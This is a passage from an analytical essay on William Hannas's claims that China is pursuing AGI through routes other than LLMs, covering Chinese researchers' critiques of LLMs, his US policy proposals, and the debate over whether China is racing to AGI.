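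The critics also have interests at stake. Hannas and colleagues warn that Western companies praise LLMs because they have invested money in them, but don't apply the same caution to Zhu and Zeng, whose laboratories exist to pursue the alternatives. Tang's doubts carry more weight in this respect because he makes his living from LLMs.

### Do LLMs lack a "reasoning engine"?

Hannas and colleagues also argue that there is "no theoretical basis" for LLM enthusiasts' hope that reasoning will "emerge" from better prediction of the next word. They accept that chain-of-thought methods, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, had improved results and probably explained o1's performance. But they think these methods leave the underlying problem unsolved, because an LLM has no core "reasoning engine".

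Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works roughly like this:

1. They give a trained LLM a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.
2. The model writes out several attempts, each with its intermediate steps.
3. A program checks the results.
4. Training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely in future.

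Tang gave an example in a January 2026 speech, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) presents in translation. Users of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model found that it couldn't write a working version of the video game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. Zhipu's engineers gathered many programming environments in which the model could test code and learn from the results. Tang showed the audience a playable game that a later version of the model had written from one sentence.

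Mathematics is a stricter test of reasoning. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

The organisers choose new problems every year, so the models couldn't recall the answers. Whatever goes on inside them, the models can carry out long chains of exact reasoning, so the authors were wrong, at least in mathematics, to think that the fixes would fall short. They could still object that nobody has added a separate reasoning module, but they define AGI by what it can do, and it is hard to see why the lack of a module should count against a system that can reason without one.

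A better defence of the critics is that today's systems are no longer just LLMs. Developers have added reinforcement learning, search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers, so perhaps the critics were right that next-word prediction was not enough. This supports the scientists who wanted to supplement LLMs, although the additions that have worked best so far draw little on brain science or robotics. It supports Zhu's position much less, because the new systems are still built around a large pretrained model.

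The additions have done most to meet the objection about reasoning, at least where a computer can check the answer. Tools also reduce hallucination by letting a model look up a fact or run its code before answering, but they help less when the model has nothing to check against. The need for computing power remains a problem, because a model that makes many attempts at every question uses more of it. Human-written data is also running short. Ke Yang (2026), in *"The Giant Wave Has Arrived"*, reports that Tang wants models to generate their own training material by competing with one another.

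The grounding objection has held up better. In the speech that ChinaTalk translated, Tang listed abilities in which people still far surpass large models, and the first was combining sight, sound and touch. Zhang could fairly point to this gap. But Tang also made closing it one of his priorities for 2026, so he evidently thinks large models can do it.

### What the critics have said since

Huang has changed his position the most. In an early 2026 interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that next-token prediction with the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, "leads toward artificial general intelligence". He thinks AGI has "already been realized to a certain extent" if the definition doesn't require self-awareness. Part of his evidence is BAAI's Emu3 model, which turns text, images and video into tokens and predicts them all in the same way. His team also adapted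 Emu3 to control a robot, and it matched models designed for robotics on a test of long action sequences.

This is very different from the three paths Huang used to recommend. He now treats embodiment as another kind of data for the same method. He keeps the grounding objection, since he still thinks that language and images from the internet are not enough and wants models to learn from physical measurements and scientific experiments too. But he dismisses the demand for a theory of intelligence first, pointing out that the Wright brothers flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics. He is promoting his own institute's model, but he was running the same institute when he doubted that such models would suffice.

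Tang still holds a middle position. In the January 2026 speech he planned to keep scaling while looking for new kinds of architecture, and he called models' memory and continual learning "still insufficient", which amounts to the forgetting objection. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would require embodiment, but he now expects models to combine the senses and complete long tasks on phones and computers first, and says that "only then" can AI enter the physical world.

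By July Tang Jie was more confident. He wrote in a letter to Zhipu's staff that models were close to a breakthrough in memory, continual learning and judging their own work, according to Yang Liang (2026), in *After Share-Price Plunge, Zhipu Boss Tang Jie Sends Internal Letter*. The company's shares had fallen by more than 19 percent the day before, which gave him good reason to sound optimistic. For now, the January assessment is the safer guide to what models can do.

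Zhu has not changed his mind. He returned to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 after seven years away and told Xiao Jing that LLMs had improved at language, conversation and tool use but remained essentially different from general intelligence. In his view, a high score or a successful tool call is outward performance that people mistake for inner intelligence. This makes his position very hard to refute, because no LLM result could count as evidence against it.

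Zhu's claims are easier to test on social intelligence, meaning the ability to guess intentions, read between the lines and work within a complex society. He thinks this is the last barrier to AGI and that every current LLM scores zero on it. The zero was already an exaggeration in 2024, when Winnie Street and colleagues found that LLMs matched adults on some tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman had shown that trivial changes to such tests could make the models of the time fail. Hannas and colleagues cite both studies, which together suggest that the ability was real but fragile.

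## What does he want the United States to do, and who disputes his picture of China?

Hannas wants the US government to set up a central body that follows foreign science through open sources, and to fund research into routes to AGI other than LLMs. He has pressed for the central body since 2020, while the call for research funding became more prominent in 2025, when he turned to Wuhan and embodied AI. Both proposals depend on his view that China is seriously pursuing AGI by several routes, but some analysts read Beijing's aims differently.

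### A centre for reading foreign science

Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues set out the fullest design in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center* (2020). They proposed an independent agency like the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. It would collect and analyse published science from around the world, then advise the government on where to invest, which foreign partnerships to seek, whom to hire and which American technology is leaking abroad.

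They argued that the United States can no longer assume that the important discoveries will happen at home. Its share of global research and development had fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than one-third, and the world's scientific literature had grown tenfold since 1980. They wanted the centre outside the intelligence community because the law makes it hard for intelligence agencies to share what they learn or compare foreign capabilities with American ones, and because the agencies prefer secret information they collect themselves.

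With colleagues, Hannas asked for a similar monitoring capability in a September 2020 report on brain research and proposed a "watchboard" for foreign science and technology in 2022. He took the idea to Congress in October 2023, where he called American monitoring of foreign science "frankly, pathetic" (House Judiciary Committee, *IP and Strategic Competition with China*, 2023). He thought it was worse than useless, because token efforts give the impression that someone is handling the job.

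By then he was willing to settle for a stand-alone unit under the Director of National Intelligence if Congress wouldn't create an independent centre. He now also wanted it to "help mitigate or interdict" foreign threats as well as study them. This fits badly with the 2020 design, because it is hard to see how a small new agency could have both the legal powers and secrecy needed to block technology transfers and the trust needed to advise universities.

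American agencies do read open sources. According to The Washington Times (2023), Hannas said he had seen intelligence reports based almost entirely on them, with "a classified snippet here and there" to justify budgets. Neither the CIA nor the Director of National Intelligence's office responded to the newspaper's questions. If he is right, part of the problem is that the government classifies analysis that companies and universities could use.

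His request to the Senate in July 2025 was more modest. Hannas (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Small Business & Entrepreneurship*, proposed five measures, and the centre was not among them. The first was to gather data on how China acquires technology and share it with American firms and universities. (CSET's website lists his House testimony under June 2025, but CSET's *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property* is the written statement from the 2023 hearing.)

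He explained the need for such data with a story in the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2026). He was once on a team that had cut some 200 bids for a large government contract to a dozen. By chance, he recognised a professor named in one of the top bids as a member of a Chinese talent programme who had written software for China's "bio industry". The team set the funding cutoff just above that company. Hannas wants officials to have lists they can check instead of relying on somebody's memory. He said he had helped start a pilot of this kind, which had some success, but few people had access to it.

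Such lists would be much easier to set up than a national centre, but they would only help to keep American technology in the country. The original purpose was to learn what a laboratory in Beijing or Wuhan had discovered, and the lists wouldn't help with that.

Congress and the White House have acted on parts of this agenda. Under a 2022 law, agencies check applicants for small-business research grants for foreign ties. At the Senate hearing, Edward Markey cited a Government Accountability Office finding that all 11 agencies had put the checks in place. But Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said that six of the Defense Department's 25 largest recipients had clear links to China and had still received nearly $180 million in 2023 and 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This is close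 to what Hannas wants for AI, except that much of the work would stay with the intelligence agencies he criticises. Neither measure creates the independent centre he described.

### The 100,000

Hannas often contrasts American efforts with a Chinese workforce of about 100,000, but the description of these people keeps changing. In the 2020 memo, Chhabra and colleagues wrote of "more than 60,000" collectors and analysts. In *China's STI Operations* (CSET, January 2021), Hannas and Chang put the number at some 100,000 and included field operatives. CSET (2022), summarising a Wall Street Journal article, called them all "analysts". Hannas told the House in 2023 that there were more than 100,000 professionals "by their admission", and in 2025 he told the Senate there were some 100,000 "operatives", which he said was the Chinese term. His Senate testimony cites the 2021 report, so the later figure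 is not a new count.

The inclusion of field operatives might account for the jump from 60,000 to 100,000. A bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what the workers do. Hannas and Chang themselves point out that the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information", so a "science and technology intelligence worker" could be what Americans would call a science librarian or a patent analyst, and the United States has plenty of those. The Chinese system also has more to do than the centre Hannas proposes, because it helps to acquire foreign technology as well as track it.

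He counts the American side much more strictly. The Washington Times reported that he had sometimes found only a handful of people seriously studying Chinese technology. Comparing that handful with 100,000 sets a narrow definition against a very broad one. China surely puts far more people on this work, and Hannas and Chang describe a system with legal foundations going back to 1958 and more than a dozen journals. But the ratio is a poor guide to how many people an American centre would need, especially now that language models can translate and sort Chinese papers cheaply.

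### Paying for other routes to AGI

Hannas's second recommendation is that the US government pay for research into alternatives to LLMs. Nobody knows which method will lead to AGI, but American companies have put most of their money into LLMs, a situation Hannas calls a "monoculture". If LLMs fall short, as the Chinese critics expect, these companies will all run into trouble together. They also have little reason to pay for the alternatives themselves, which might take decades to produce anything.

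In a September 2025 commentary for CSET, he drew two lessons from China. The first is to try several approaches, rather than simply switch from relying on one to relying on another. The second is to back them "with national resources". According to CSET, he told Newsweek that spending billions more on data centres would not be enough and that "competing approaches are needed".

Hannas warned the House in 2023 against taking comfort in China's supposed lag in language models. He said the Chinese weren't far behind, could use such models without leading the field, and could "beg, borrow, and steal" what they lacked. DeepSeek's R1 model bore out the first point 15 months later. But he thought the most important reason for concern was China's pursuit of other paths to AGI.

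The proposal makes sense as insurance. A research programme costs far less than the data centres, and would be worth having even if LLMs were quite likely to succeed. But Hannas doesn't say in the commentary how much to spend or how officials should choose among unproven ideas. The United States has already begun some related work. Its federal BRAIN Initiative has funded neuroscience since 2013, and companies such as Google and Tesla are working on robots.

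Washington's position on this has been contradictory. The AI Action Plan called for investment in research that might lead to new AI paradigms, which is close to what Hannas recommends. That same month, Markey complained at the Senate hearing that the administration was cutting the NSF by 57 percent. Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reminded him that the president had only proposed the cuts and Congress would decide. Hannas told the senators that rebuilding American research, entrepreneurship and production was "the only sure way out".

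He also compares China's pursuit of AGI with its state-led rise in solar panels. American scientists built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but Chinese manufacturers, with heavy state support, came to dominate the industry half a century later. By then engineers knew that solar cells worked, and the remaining problem was to make them cheaply. Manufacturers learn to do that by making a lot of them, and officials could track progress by the price per watt. Nobody knows how to get general intelligence out of a spiking network or a simulated society, so manufacturers don't yet have a working design to make more cheaply.

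Hannas gives a reason to doubt the comparison. He told the Senate that China excels at commercialising technology but had "never set the world on fire" with theoretical discoveries. He had been surprised to learn of Chinese "commercialization centers", some of them two-person storefronts and others tall complexes, whose only purpose is to bring foreign or Chinese inventions to market. In his written testimony, he went further and said that a Chinese disposition toward "holistic thought" has hindered basic science since antiquity. This is close to the argument of his 2003 book, but it is in tension with his warning that China may be the first to find a new route to AGI. It is also in tension with what he told the House two years before his Senate testimony, that China's inability to create in AI was a myth.

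The solar comparison works much better for robots, because motors, sensors and batteries get cheaper as factories make more of them. China could also deploy embodied AI on a large scale no matter who invented the software. But this is mainly a reason to help American companies manufacture and sell what they invent, and only a weak reason to fund brain-inspired AI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Analysts at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere think China puts efficiency and wide adoption ahead of a race to AGI. In September 2025 The Wire China called the idea of such a race "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". Two analysts argued in Foreign Policy that Washington and Silicon Valley had become entranced by AGI while China concentrated on steady improvement and everyday use, especially in robotics (Semafor, *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say*, 2025). Eric Schmidt, the former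 head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, have made similar arguments.

Good evidence supports this view. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Even CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* acknowledges that most of the Chinese papers Hannas's own team came across dealt with routine applications.

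Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who testified beside Hannas in the Senate, is as worried about China as he is. But she said the Communist Party was winning "because they aren't racing". In her view, China acquires advanced technology cheaply, puts its resources into applying it on a large scale, and uses the results to control supply chains. She added that Beijing also places "targeted risk-adjusted bets" in a few fields where being first matters. If AGI is one of those fields, her account is fairly close to Hannas's, although the bets would be a small part of the strategy she describes.

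Replying to Schmidt and Shanahan in the September 2025 commentary, Hannas agreed that the United States concentrates too narrowly on LLMs and that China is ahead in spreading AI through society. But he thinks they overlook the state-sponsored work on AGI that China is pursuing at the same time. In his view, Chinese scientists see no contradiction between spreading AI and pursuing AGI, and several of those he cites consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI. He and Chang told Kuo that when Chinese and Americans talk about AGI, they have "the same endgame" in mind.

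Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, also rejects the choice between adoption and AGI. In his account, the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into large-scale products. He quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying that AGI is a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents Alibaba's statements as a challenge to the common belief that China cares only about applications.

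Hannas and Johnson have the stronger case that important people in China want AGI. Some plainly do, and the government funds a number of them. But a race also requires urgency, and a country can support AGI research for decades without hurrying or giving up anything else for it. Chinese and American writers mean the same thing by AGI, but we can't infer from this how soon Beijing wants it or how much it will give up to get it.

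Wu's remarks also support only part of Hannas's case. They are evidence that China wants AGI, but not that it has chosen a different route, because Alibaba develops the Qwen language models and rents out computing power. The same is true of DeepSeek's ambitions, since it pursues AGI through large models. Hannas is right to include DeepSeek among China's several paths, but this means the best-known Chinese companies are relying on the same approach as the Americans and would stall too if LLMs did.

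### Money and chips

A government can announce a plan without putting much money behind it, so it would help to know how China divides its AI spending. In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that large models still take "a significant part" of China's AI investment, which could mean a third or nine-tenths.

The few sums in his reports are small. At the 2023 House hearing, John Brennan of Scale AI, an American company that prepares AI training data, put the Chinese government's AI investment that year at $14.75 billion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain-mapping project, at about $84 million over ten years, would cost less than a thousandth of that each year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out BIGAI, robotics and local governments, and because Brennan was urging Congress to keep investing. Embodied AI gets much more official attention, but Beijing's figure of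 100 billion yuan is a target for the size of an industry, not a research budget. These numbers fit a small hedge on alternatives to LLMs much better than a large bet on them.

China may also be looking at other routes because American export controls leave it short of advanced AI chips. That shortage gives it good reason to want AI that learns from less data and runs on less power, even if its scientists have no objection to LLMs in principle. If this is the motive, the United States would have less reason to copy the policy, because it doesn't have the same shortage.

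The chip shortage can't explain how the interest began, because China's effort to merge AI and neuroscience was already six years old, and BIGAI almost two, when Washington imposed broad restrictions on advanced AI chips in October 2022. But the push for embodied AI came almost entirely after the restrictions, and the SpikingBrain team advertises the kind of savings that a country short of chips would want. If China gets all the chips it needs and keeps funding brain-inspired and embodied AI as a path to AGI, that will be much better evidence for Hannas's reading than any plan published so far.
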